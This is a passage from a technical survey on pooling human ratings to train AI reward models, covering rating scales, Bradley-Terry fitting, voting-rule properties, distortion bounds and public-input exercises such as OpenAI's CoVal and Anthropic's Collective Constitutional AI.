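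Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, studied what a developer can learn from a small number of raters. Thirty-nine crowdworkers in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5. One question was how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives of different generations at holiday gatherings.

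The researchers split the raters into groups of 20 and 19. They then tried to predict how the 19 had spread their grades on each question, using the grades of some of the 20. They compared two methods:

- *Regularised averaging* takes the spread of the available grades and pulls it towards the typical spread over all questions, since a few raters may be unrepresentative.
- The learned method is a small neural network, trained on other questions to predict the spread among the 19 from the individual grades of the first group.

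| Scale | How many fewer raters the learned method needed |
|---|---|
| Two points | Almost none (17 instead of 18) |
| Five points | About 44% (10 instead of 18) |
| Eleven points | About 54% |

Regularised averaging predicts each part of the spread of grades separately. To estimate what share of the population would give −2 or lower, it counts how many of the available raters did so. Grades of −1 and +5 both count as "higher than −2", although they suggest different things about how everyone else would grade. The learned method can use the exact grades and what it has learned about each rater. If a usually harsh rater gives +3, most other people probably liked the option a lot. When only two grades are possible, counting raters this way loses no detail about their grades.

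The raters used only the 11-point scale, and the researchers made the shorter versions by merging grades. The experiment therefore measures how much information merging loses, and people might grade differently if they saw only two or five choices. All the raters came from one country and answered every question, whereas most AI raters see a small part of the data.

Kagrecha and colleagues also tried a task closer to reward-model training, in which the method predicts only which side of the scale people choose. The savings were smaller, about 29% on a five-point scale and 36% on an eleven-point scale. The learned method also needs extra grades for training. In their example with 10,000 questions and a five-point scale, this reduces the saving from about 30% to 20%, so the method needs 160,000 grades instead of 200,000.

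Predicting a population's grades is a different task from choosing a target. If the method correctly predicts that 60% of people would give an answer +5 and 40% would give it −5, the developer still has to decide whether to use that answer. The learned method also uses each rater's grades as evidence of how other people would grade, rather than counting them as votes. It can give more weight to raters whose grades predict the majority's well, and nothing in its training guarantees that a higher grade from a particular rater will raise the predicted average. So monotonicity and equal treatment of raters may fail even if the developer picks the option with the highest predicted average.

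### Remedies and what they assume

The easiest remedy is to rescale each rater's grades to the same average and spread. This would produce a tie in the example with ten bold and ten cautious raters. Rescaling assumes that differences in average and spread come entirely from habit, and Benjamin and colleagues object that it confuses habits with real differences in opinion. A rater who saw mostly bad answers should have a low average, and rescaling would hide that. Rescaling also gives up independence, as the theorem about private zeros and units implies.

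With *anchoring vignettes*, everyone grades the same few reference cases, and the analyst uses those grades to convert the rest. Suppose a cautious rater gives two reference cases 4 and 7, while the panel's averages for them are 2 and 8. Each of this rater's points then equals two of the panel's, so a grade of 5 becomes a 4. The conversion doesn't depend on the options, so it preserves independence as long as the reference cases stay the same when the list of options changes.

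The method assumes that everyone sees the reference cases the same way, and that people grade them by the same standard as everything else. The economist Angus Deaton doubted the first assumption, because people may imagine the missing details of a case differently. When the cases are AI behaviours, raters' opinions can also affect the results. If a rater gives a reference answer a low grade because it is a refusal and they dislike refusals, their opinion will be treated as a habit of grading low. Uncontroversial reference answers, such as a clear and correct answer to a simple factual question, would be safer. But those may all get very high or very low grades, and Benjamin and colleagues found that people's grading habits can differ in one part of the scale and not in another.

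Converting individual grades is also unreliable. If the cautious rater had given the second reference answer a 5 instead of a 7, their grade of 5 would become an 8. Even with 18 calibration questions, the typical error in a person's estimated stretcher was 0.27, almost as large as the real differences between people. Benjamin and colleagues therefore recommend correcting averages for a whole population, not each person's answers. They also showed that correcting for scale use brings people's ratings of their own height closer to their height in real units. That is good evidence that the method works for scale habits in general, but people disagree far less about height than about how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

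*Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) tested a different kind of calibration on AI answers. Raters judged answers to questions about documents and explained their judgements. GPT-4 then used each judgement and explanation to assign a score from 0 to 100 according to a rubric. The new scores were close to those that experts assigned in the same way, but the raters' overall agreement with each other didn't change. The method assumes that GPT-4 interprets everyone's explanations equally well and that the rubric's scale is the right one. A rubric can specify how many points to take off for a missing fact, but writing one for a moral question would mean settling much of what the developer wanted to ask the raters.

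Labelled grades, like those in majority judgment, depend on a shared understanding of the words. Labels also affect how people answer. In another of Harzing's studies, respondents used the ends of a ten-point scale more when they were labelled as opposites ("Australian" and "Chinese") than when they were labelled as low and high performance. Detailed guidelines for each grade can make trained raters more consistent, but mostly by replacing their own standards with the developer's. Such guidelines are therefore better suited to testing whether a response breaks a rule than to surveying people about what the rule should be.

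A developer could also ask how much people would pay to get one answer instead of another, as at least one AI dataset does. This gives everyone the same unit, but a dollar is usually worth less to richer people. Someone rich may offer $20 for an answer they slightly prefer, while someone poor offers $2 for one they care about a great deal. Adding up the offers would remove the effect of differences in how people use a rating scale, but it would give richer people more influence.

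Asking people to rank the options avoids most of these assumptions, but rankings don't record how strongly people feel. Harzing and colleagues found that ranking eliminated the response styles they studied. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a multilingual dataset of comparisons instead of grades, with at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts.

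## Model-training experiments and theory: grades, comparisons and fitted scores

Comparisons avoid most of the problems of rating scales and make up most of the data that developers use to train reward models. Raters give no grades in this data, so the method that turns their choices into scores determines how much each person's opinion counts.

### From choices to scores

The standard method uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response y a score r(y) and assumes that raters prefer y to z with probability

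σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response whose score is 1 point higher wins about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most likely.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda rule if the developer knows how often raters prefer each response to every other response, and if each response can have any score.

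1. At the best fit, no small change to a response's score can improve the fit. This is true only if the response's predicted win rates, averaged over all opponents, equal its observed win rates averaged in the same way.
2. A response's average predicted win rate goes up with its score. The relationship is the same for every response, because they all face the same opponents (a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win).
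3. A response with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher score.

A response's average win rate is its Borda score on another scale, since it measures the share of other responses that a typical rater ranks below it. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already derived the first step's equation in 1929.

Here is the result for the chatbot case, where P gives a verdict, Q sets out both sides and R declines:

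| | Wins against P | Wins against Q | Wins against R | Average win rate | Fitted score | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 6 |
| Q | 0.4 | | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 8.4 |
| R | 0.4 | 0.4 | | 0.4 | −0.27 | 5.2 |

P comes first, although Q has the highest average grade. The fitted scores don't reproduce the individual win rates either. They predict that P beats Q 57% of the time and R 63%. Both rates are actually 60%, so the predictions are right only on average.

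Before fitting, many developers replace conflicting choices on each pair with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the method into Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head wins. P would still come first, with two wins to Q's one.

### Paraphrases change the scores

A response's average win rate depends on which opponents it faces, so adding near-copies of one response can change the order of two others. Suppose seven raters rank P over Q over R and three rank Q over R over P. The developer then adds a paraphrase of the refusal R that raters can't tell apart from the original.

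| | P, Q and R | With a paraphrase of R |
|---|---|---|
| P's average win rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Q's average win rate | 0.65 | 0.77 |

All ten raters prefer Q to the refusal, so Q gains another unanimous win over a weak response and overtakes P. If every rater graded every response on an absolute standard, the paraphrase would not change the totals for P and Q.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding a near-copy of an existing response can substantially change the scores the standard method produces. They propose weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. A new paraphrase then takes most of its weight from the response it copies. In their example, three responses are at three corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy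 of that response brings the pair's combined weight to 0.42, so the other two responses lose only a little influence.

They tested this on descriptions of Paris written by a language model, which also played three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, descriptions about romance had the highest average score, but adding near-copies put art first. With the weights, adding near-copies barely changed the scores. The test shows that the problem can occur in realistic text, but not how often it occurs with real raters, because the raters were simulated.

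The weights also depend on how the developer measures distance between responses, usually by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Procaccia and colleagues assume that raters value nearby responses about equally, but two answers that differ only in a drug's dose might be close on this measure and still seem very different to a doctor.

### How much strength of feeling survives

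Choices can reveal something about how strongly people feel if people are less consistent when they care less. Suppose each rater in the chatbot case chooses between two answers with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, using their own grades as scores. The three raters who grade P 10 and Q 8 would then pick Q over P about 12% of the time, while the other two would almost never pick P over Q. The average win rates become 0.59 for Q, 0.56 for P and 0.35 for R, so Q comes first, as it does with grades.

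This works only if inconsistency reflects weak preferences. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and accurate health information over dangerous medical advice. The two win rates would be almost equal, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

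Even when inconsistency does reflect strength, large differences count for too little. In this example, raters choose between A and B, and someone with a 10-point preference picks the worse answer 1% of the time:

| | Share of raters | A | B | How often they pick A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 19% | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Majority | 81% | 0 | 1 | 39% |
| Everyone | | 1.9 (average) | 0.8 (average) | 50% |

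A has more than twice B's average grade, but the developer sees an even split. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but their choices are only about four times as far from 50%, because a win rate can't go above 100%. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) makes the same point with the example of a chatbot for students. A minority of low-income students cared a great deal about information on Pell Grants, US government grants for students with financial need, and training on comparisons gave their wishes too little weight.

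Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad such losses can get. They define a method's *distortion* as the highest average utility any allowed model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people might get only half the benefit they could have had.

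They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a rater prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how consistent raters are and is the same for everyone. They also assume unlimited comparisons and consider one request at a time, so their bounds leave out errors from small samples and from extending scores to new requests.

If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

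(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

This is close to β/2 when β is large. The proof uses a population like the one in the last table, but with many answers like B. Raters are evenly split on every pair, so the data don't identify A, and a method that guesses will almost always pick one of the others. The formula compares the effect of a point of utility on a rater's choices when the gap between two answers is tiny with its average effect over the largest possible gap. If raters pick the worst answer over the best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34.

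| Method | Distortion if the model can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About β/2, the best possible | About β/2, the best possible |
| Standard training | At least about β and at most about β²/4, for large β | Can grow exponentially with β |

*Nash learning from human feedback* searches, without fitting scores, for a model whose responses raters prefer at least half the time to those of any other allowed model. For a single request and a model that can change freely, the result is a maximal lottery. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method reaches the best possible guarantee in both columns. The model it finds wins at least half of its comparisons with the model that has the highest average utility, so the latter's advantage in utility can't exceed the gap between small and large preferences in the formula.

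The exponential loss in the last cell arises because a response's score depends on which other responses it is compared with. Suppose β is again 4.6, and 96% of people grade three responses A 2.2, B 0 and C 10, while 4% grade them A 0, B 10 and C 0. The average grade is 2.1 for A and 0.4 for B, and raters would prefer A to B about 70% of the time. But if the developer compares A and B almost entirely with C, B wins 4.9% of its comparisons and A only 4.6%, so B gets the higher score. This wouldn't matter if the model could switch to C, the best response. But if the starting model almost never produces C and the trained model has to stay close to it, training moves the model from A towards B.

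Developers keep models close to their starting point, so the second column is more realistic. But Gölz and colleagues rely on a large mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those the starting model produces, and they leave open how well standard training does when the two match. They also prove that the distortion of standard training has no upper limit if some pairs of responses are much more likely to appear together than others.

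Nash learning has a better worst case, but it isn't better on every panel. With the inconsistent raters above, P still beats Q 53% of the time and R 60% of the time, so Nash learning would choose P, while the standard method puts Q first.

### Asking how much an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers should directly collect information about how strong preferences are. They prove that no training method can always find the most preferred model from data that record only which response is better for each request. Their proof uses two models, each better than the other on one of two requests, and two possible developers who disagree about which request matters more. The developers would give identical answers about which responses are better, so a method that uses only those answers must choose the same model for both and will be wrong for one of them.

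To find out how much the difference between two responses matters, Whitfill and Slocum paid five people to compare more than 25,000 pairs. For each pair, the labellers picked the better response and stated the most they would hypothetically pay to get it instead of the other. They reported informally that this took 6 to 10% longer than just choosing.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the choices and another on the stated amounts, and used each to predict amounts it hadn't seen. The model trained on amounts had 56% lower squared error. This shows the amounts aren't just noise, although one would expect a model to be better at predicting the kind of data it trained on.

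They also ran a small test with two models that differed on only three requests, so people could say which whole model they preferred. In 401 trials, training on amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for training on choices. In a simulation with labels from an existing reward model, training on the size of the score gaps produced an average score 50% higher than training on which response won.

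The benefits were less clear with the real data and ordinary training:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the labeller's choice | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the responses differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where they differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

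One would expect this pattern if the amounts direct training towards differences that matter more. But most of the gaps are small, Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for them, and both models agree with the labellers barely more often than chance. The two models scored about the same on tests of knowledge such as MMLU.

These results don't settle how to combine the grades of people who disagree. Whitfill and Slocum say they are modelling one preference, the developer's, and not a conflict between people. They suggest dividing each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, which is harmless if all the labellers are measuring the same preference in different units. But if the labellers want different things, this rescaling violates independence and can make an option lose because someone raised its grade.

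### Experiments on scales and pooling rules

Few experiments change the rating scale or the pooling rule and then train a model on the result. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports one that did, in which 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated AI responses to requests that involved gender. Each person rated five responses from 1 to 5 on toxicity and four other qualities. Each of the 1,761 responses had about three raters, who disagreed about 85% of the time.

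The researchers made several versions of the toxicity ratings and used each to train seven language models. They measured how much the training reduced the toxicity of the models' own responses.

| Version of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, every rating kept | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | −0.198 |
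| Five-point scale, average rounded to a whole grade | −0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority's grade | −0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one rater's grade | −0.146 |
| Five-point scale, only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority's grade, but it also gave the models about three times as many ratings to learn from. Training only on unanimous responses did worst, probably in large part because it discarded most of the data. Averaging is a fairer comparison with the majority's grade, since both leave at most one grade per response, and it reduced toxicity about 45% more. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's, about half the difference between averaging and using the majority's grade.

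The experiment gives averaging some support, but it doesn't show that averaging represents raters better. A rule that exaggerated everyone's objections might reduce toxicity more while misrepresenting what people think. A better test would ask the raters, or others like them, which of the trained models they preferred. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, also scored the results, although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Like the study by Kagrecha and colleagues, the experiment created its shorter scales by merging existing grades instead of collecting new ratings.

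### When fitting undoes the guarantees

Suppose the developer has complete ballots with numerical grades and averages them correctly. A reward model extends those averages to ungraded responses by fitting a pattern that predicts them from the responses' features, and this pattern may not match the averages exactly.

Suppose three responses are described by a single feature, such as the number of caveats, and every rater grades the first response above the second. The developer fits a straight line to the average grades by least squares, the usual method, which minimises the sum of the squared errors.

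| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average grade | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Fitted score | 3.83 | 6.33 | 8.83 |
| Fitted score without the third response | 5 | 4 | |

The third response's high grade tilts the line upwards, so the reward model ranks the second response above the first, even though every rater prefers the first. Without the third response, the line passes through both averages and the model ranks the first response above the second. The fitted scores therefore violate unanimity and independence, even though the averages satisfy both.

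A higher grade can even drop a response below one it had outscored. Suppose three responses have feature values 0, 2 and 3 and average grades 6, 5 and 6. The fitted scores are 5.79, 5.64 and 5.57, so the second response is ahead of the third. If raters increase the second response's average from 5 to 7, the fitted line slopes up instead of down. The scores become 6.21, 6.36 and 6.43, so the second response falls behind the third.

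The fitted scores also fail the participation criterion. Suppose a single rater gave the original grades of 6, 5 and 6, and the first response wins with a fitted score of 5.79. A second rater then grades the three responses 4, 10 and 3. The averages become 5, 7.5 and 4.5, and the fitted scores become 5.61, 5.68 and 5.71. The third response now wins, although the new rater prefers the first response to the third.

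Consistency still holds in this simple setting. If two groups grade the same responses, the pooled group's fitted scores are a weighted average of the two groups' fitted scores, so a response that ranks first in both groups also ranks first overall.

Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that unanimity can fail even when the reward model is able to represent each rater perfectly, so the problem is not limited to models like the straight line, which cannot match averages of 5, 4 and 10. In Halpern and colleagues' description of the result, each response has a fixed list of features, and the reward model and each rater's preferences all follow weighted sums of those features. The developer sees every rater's choice on every pair and fits the reward model's weights with the Bradley-Terry method or any of a wide range of similar ones. In some cases, every rater prefers one response to another,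 but the fitted reward model ranks them the other way.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, build an example that helps explain why. Two thirds of the raters care only about one feature, and the rest care only about a second. Most of the responses trade the features off, so a response that scores one point higher on the first scores two points lower on the second. The majority prefers the responses that score higher on the first feature. The developer can reproduce that order by giving both features a weight of −1, because the extra point on the first feature then lowers the total by one while the two lost points on the second raise it by two. Given where the responses lie, these weights best fit all the disputed pairs. But if one response is only slightly better than another on both features, every rater prefers it and the reward model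 gives it a lower score. Correcting that mistake would improve the fit on one close pair but worsen it on many others.

Grades would prevent this failure. If each rater's grades are a weighted sum of the features, so are the average grades, and a least-squares fit reproduces them exactly. The conflict arises because the Bradley-Terry method infers the size of people's preferences from how often each option wins, and the inferred sizes may not match any weighted sum of the features.

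With comparisons, unanimity can still fail when the reward model is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for a polynomial of any fixed degree, and for a neural network with one hidden layer and any fixed width of at least two, if its parameters have a suitable limit. Their examples use more responses as the model becomes more flexible. They also show that, under further assumptions, a weighted sum can respect unanimity if the compared pairs differ equally often in every direction of the feature space and always by the same distance. Even then, the fitted order can go against consistent majorities.

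Ge and colleagues proposed a different repair, a voting rule that allows only rankings that respect unanimity and that a weighted sum can produce. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) points out that both repairs need favourable conditions. Ge and colleagues' repair assumes that a weighted sum can represent each rater's ranking, while Hollender and Kraiczy's requires control over which comparisons the developer collects.

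These theorems show that failures are possible, not that they are common. Large groups of raters are rarely unanimous, and many developers train the features together with the weights instead of fixing the features in advance. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when a few written principles take the place of raters, as in Constitutional AI. A response could then get a lower reward than one that is less helpful and more toxic.

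### Training uses the size of the gaps

An election needs only a winner, but training uses the scores themselves. In the standard method, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If the model can adjust each response's probability freely, the best result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(k × score)

where k sets how strongly training pushes towards high scores. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, but stretching the gaps between them does.

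Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to give P, Q or R, and k is 1. If the scores are the average grades, the trained model gives Q 88% of the time and P 8%. If they are the Bradley-Terry scores from the first table, it gives P 43% of the time and Q 33%. These shares are close because the Bradley-Terry scores are close. With the same scores, raising k to 10 increases P's share to 93%. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong training can magnify a small error in the scores in this way.

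The trained model won't necessarily give the highest-scoring answer most of the time. If the chatbot starts with a 99% chance of P and a 1% chance of Q, training on the average grades with k at 1 raises Q's share only to 10%. Training on the totals of 30 and 42 raises it to 99.9%, because the gap between the scores is five times as large. Totals and averages give the same winner on complete ballots, but training on them produces different models unless the developer adjusts k to match.

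The size of the gaps also matters across requests, because a model can't always improve on every request at once. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 requests through a training run on comparisons, the fit improved overall but got worse for 27% of the requests. When the scores come from grades, requests with large gaps have more influence on these trade-offs. If the people who grade medical answers use only the middle of the scale while those who grade jokes use all of it, training will put too little weight on the medical answers.

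## Public-input exercises run by AI developers: which rules were used

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compares the judgements of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the Model Spec, the document in which the company sets out how it wants its models to behave. Participants, who didn't read the Model Spec, each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their rankings in writing. They also graded criteria that a good response might meet, and OpenAI later pooled those grades in a separate project.

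### From rankings to a revised Model Spec

OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure doesn't show how the disagreement was spread among participants. Everyone could have disagreed with the model on a fifth of the comparisons, in which case the Model Spec suits everybody fairly well. Or a fifth of the participants could have disagreed with it on every comparison, in which case the Model Spec doesn't reflect that minority's views at all.

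OpenAI then looked for changes to the Model Spec in two ways. In the automated one, a reasoning model studied the disagreements and proposed new wording, and OpenAI selected the proposals that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. If "closer" means putting more pairs of responses in the order that participants chose, the ideal result for a prompt is the ranking given by the *Kemeny rule*, which disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs. The Kemeny rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, because more voters agree than disagree with moving it above any rival. It therefore fails participation, by Moulin's theorem, with four options and at least twelve voters, and OpenAI's prompts had four responses and about 17 participants each. The comparison is loose, though, because OpenAI was adjusting one text that covers every prompt and couldn't choose the best ranking for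 each.

In the other method, a researcher read the participants' answers and proposed changes. A reasoning model then judged whether the participants' written explanations supported each change. This method used no voting rule, and it found some things that the automated search missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent.

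OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. They also considered risks that participants had little reason to think about, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. This was sensible, since participants judged each prompt in isolation. OpenAI notes, for instance, that they judged erotica without weighing children's safety. But because the reviewers could overrule any result, the final text has none of the guarantees of a voting rule, even if the pooling before it does. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

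OpenAI has kept this arrangement. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final updates. Public input is one of several sources of proposals.

### CoVal: between a total and an average

The grades from the same study come much closer to score voting. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released them as a dataset in January 2026 (*CoVal*). After ranking the four responses to a prompt, participants saw six criteria and graded each from −10 to 10. A positive grade meant a response should do what the criterion described, a negative grade meant it should avoid that, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and grade their own criteria. Nobody else saw these, so each has only its author's grade.

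The researchers used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, which left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, or about 15 per prompt on average. If everyone who saw a prompt graded the same six criteria, roughly nine of those 15 are write-ins with one grade each.

Each criterion gets a weight, which is its average grade times the fourth root of the number of people who graded it. If n raters give a criterion grades that add up to S, their average is m = S/n, and

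weight = m × n^(1/4) = S/n^(3/4)

A criterion's weight lies between the total and the average of its grades, nearer to the average. Hitzig and colleagues wanted criteria with more raters to count for more, but with diminishing returns. At the same average grade, a criterion needs sixteen times as many raters to double its weight.

An additional supporter can lower a criterion's weight. A criterion with a single grade of 10 has a weight of 10. If a second person gives it a 5, the average falls to 7.5 and the weight to 7.5 × 2^(1/4) ≈ 8.9, although both people want responses to meet the criterion.

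To find out when this happens, suppose a new rater gives a criterion with a positive average the grade r. The weight becomes (S + r)/(n + 1)^(3/4), which is higher than before only if

r > S × [(1 + 1/n)^(3/4) − 1]

When n is large, the expression in square brackets is close to 3/(4n). Since S = nm, the new grade has to exceed about three quarters of the current average. When n is 1, it has to exceed 68% of the existing grade, so if a criterion's only grade is 10, the second has to be above 6.8.

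| Rule | Weight | A new grade r raises the weight if |
|---|---|---|
| Total | S | r is above 0 |
| CoVal | S/n^(3/4) | r is above about ¾ of m |
| Average | S/n | r is above m |

In the data OpenAI collected, each write-in has only one grade. If the same people graded all six shared criteria on a prompt, those criteria also have equal numbers of raters, so ranking them by weight gives the same order as ranking them by total. The problem comes from adding the weights of shared criteria to those of write-ins.

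### How CoVal scores a response

A response's score on a prompt is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest sum possible on that prompt. A model's overall score is its average score over all prompts.

Some of the guarantees of score voting still hold here. If a rater gives a criterion a higher grade, responses that meet it gain on those that don't, so the scores are monotonic. With the criteria fixed, a response's score doesn't depend on which other responses are on the list, so independence holds and a duplicate response can't change the order of the others. But participants wrote their criteria after seeing four particular responses, and different responses might have prompted different criteria.

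Participation can fail. Suppose one response meets only the shared criterion A, and another meets only the shared criterion B and a write-in that its author graded 10. Sixteen people have already graded A and B. A seventeenth, who has no view on the write-in, gives A a 4 and B a 3.

| | First response (A) | Second response (B and the write-in) |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen raters | 129/8 = 16.1 | 48/8 + 10 = 16.0 |
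| Seventeen raters | 133/8.37 = 15.9 | 51/8.37 + 10 = 16.1 |

The new rater prefers what the first response does, but their grades rank the second response higher. A's weight falls because a 4 is well below three quarters of A's average, while the write-in keeps its weight of 10.

Write-ins have a lot of influence under this formula. One person's 10 weighs as much as an average of 5 from sixteen people. People who want the same thing also get more influence by writing separate criteria. If eight participants each write a version of the same criterion and grade it 10, the combined weight is 80, compared with 16.8 if they all grade one shared criterion 10. Duplicate criteria are therefore a problem, although duplicate responses are not. A prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, for example, has at least four differently worded criteria for including evidence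 from places that have tried one.

A participant who understood the formula could exploit this. If sixteen people have given a shared criterion an average of 5, a new grade of 10 raises its weight from 10 to 10.75. If the participant instead writes a paraphrase of the criterion and grades that 10, it adds 10 points of weight, about thirteen times as much. There is no sign that anyone did this, and the participants had no obvious reason to, but a developer who announced the formula before a large public consultation would encourage it.

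The specification can contradict itself, because the formula averages each criterion separately. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context. Both have positive averages. This can happen even if every participant is consistent. Suppose six people give the first criterion a 10 and the second a −2, and four people do the reverse. The averages are then 5.2 and 2.8, so the specification favors both criteria, though hardly any response could satisfy both.

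Averaging positive and negative grades can also hide conflict. If half the raters grade a criterion 10 and the other half grade it −10, its weight is zero, the same as one that nobody cares about. Because scores are divided by the highest achievable score, they wouldn't change if everyone halved all their grades on a prompt. A prompt that people feel strongly about therefore counts no more than one they barely care about.

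### Four criteria instead of fifteen

Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, CoVal-core, which avoids some of these problems. They first reworded criteria describing things to avoid as instructions not to do them, so that every weight was positive. Next they merged criteria with the same meaning and adjusted the scores, then looked for up to four criteria with the highest average grades that didn't conflict or repeat each other. Language models did much of this work, and people reviewed it. About 95% of prompts have four criteria, and the rest have two or three. For the polygyny prompt, the final list leaves out both of the conflicting criteria.

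A response's score on CoVal-core is the share of the criteria it meets. Grades help determine which criteria are included, but a criterion with an average grade of 9 then counts the same as one with an average of 5. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5-Chat's response met two of the four criteria. It lost a quarter of the points for not encouraging the parent to express unconditional love, and another quarter for not including at least three conversation starters and a short script.

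The result depends heavily on which criteria are judged compatible. In that example, the other two criteria were that the response should keep a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions, and that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The process kept both, though some participants would probably have considered them contradictory.

Merging removes the advantage of writing the same criterion many times. Selecting by average grade creates another problem, because a write-in graded only by its author, who gave it a 10, has the highest possible average. The list can also exclude every criterion that a large minority favors. If 60% of raters give four criteria a 10 and another four a 0, while the other 40% do the opposite, the averages are 6 and 4, and the majority's criteria fill all four places. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the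 short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

### What the validation tested

To test the scores, the researchers had 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new participants, rank responses to 140 of the prompts. Each prompt had three responses: the original favourite, a rewrite designed to meet more of the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

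| | CoVal-full | CoVal-core |
|---|---|---|
| Share of individual choices won by the higher-scoring response | Just over 60% | Just over 60% |
| Share of pairs in the same order as in the crowd's ranking | 75% | 76% |
| The same, for the four responses in the original study | 61% | 58% |

Guessing would get 50% on each measure. The first figure is lower than the second at least partly because people disagree. If 65% of raters prefer one response to another, a score that always matches the majority will still mispredict 35% of individual choices. The researchers caution against comparing the second row with the third, because the new responses had a narrower range of scores than the original ones.

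The results don't specifically support the fourth root. CoVal-core doesn't use the size of the weights once it has its four criteria, and it did just as well as the full version. The two versions ordered about 90% of pairs the same way. A better test of the formula would score the same responses with totals, plain averages and fourth-root weights, and include prompts on which the three give different results.

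The crowd's ranking also depends on a choice of voting rule. Hitzig and colleagues averaged each response's position across raters, which is the Borda rule. In the chatbot case, where P gives a verdict and Q sets out both sides, Borda puts P first, but adding up the grades puts Q first. A score that accurately reflected how strongly those five raters felt would therefore count as wrong when tested against the Borda ranking.

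Hitzig and colleagues describe CoVal as a prototype for diagnosing how models behave and where people disagree, and say there is no single correct way to pool preferences. They warn that training a model to raise the score could produce checklist-style responses and amplify biased criteria. Scores tend to be lower on prompts with more criteria, because it is harder to meet them all. The criteria represent the participants' views, and OpenAI notes that some may conflict with its own principles, so a high score doesn't commit the company to anything.

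### Consensus across opinion groups

Anthropic had worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, on an earlier exercise that didn't use a numerical scale. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults helped write principles for a language model in 2023. They used Polis, an online platform where people add short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on them. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates and unsuitable ones. Each person voted on only about 34, so most of each ballot was blank.

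The software sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. The researchers then scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*:

consensus = (share of group one that agrees) × (share of group two that agrees)

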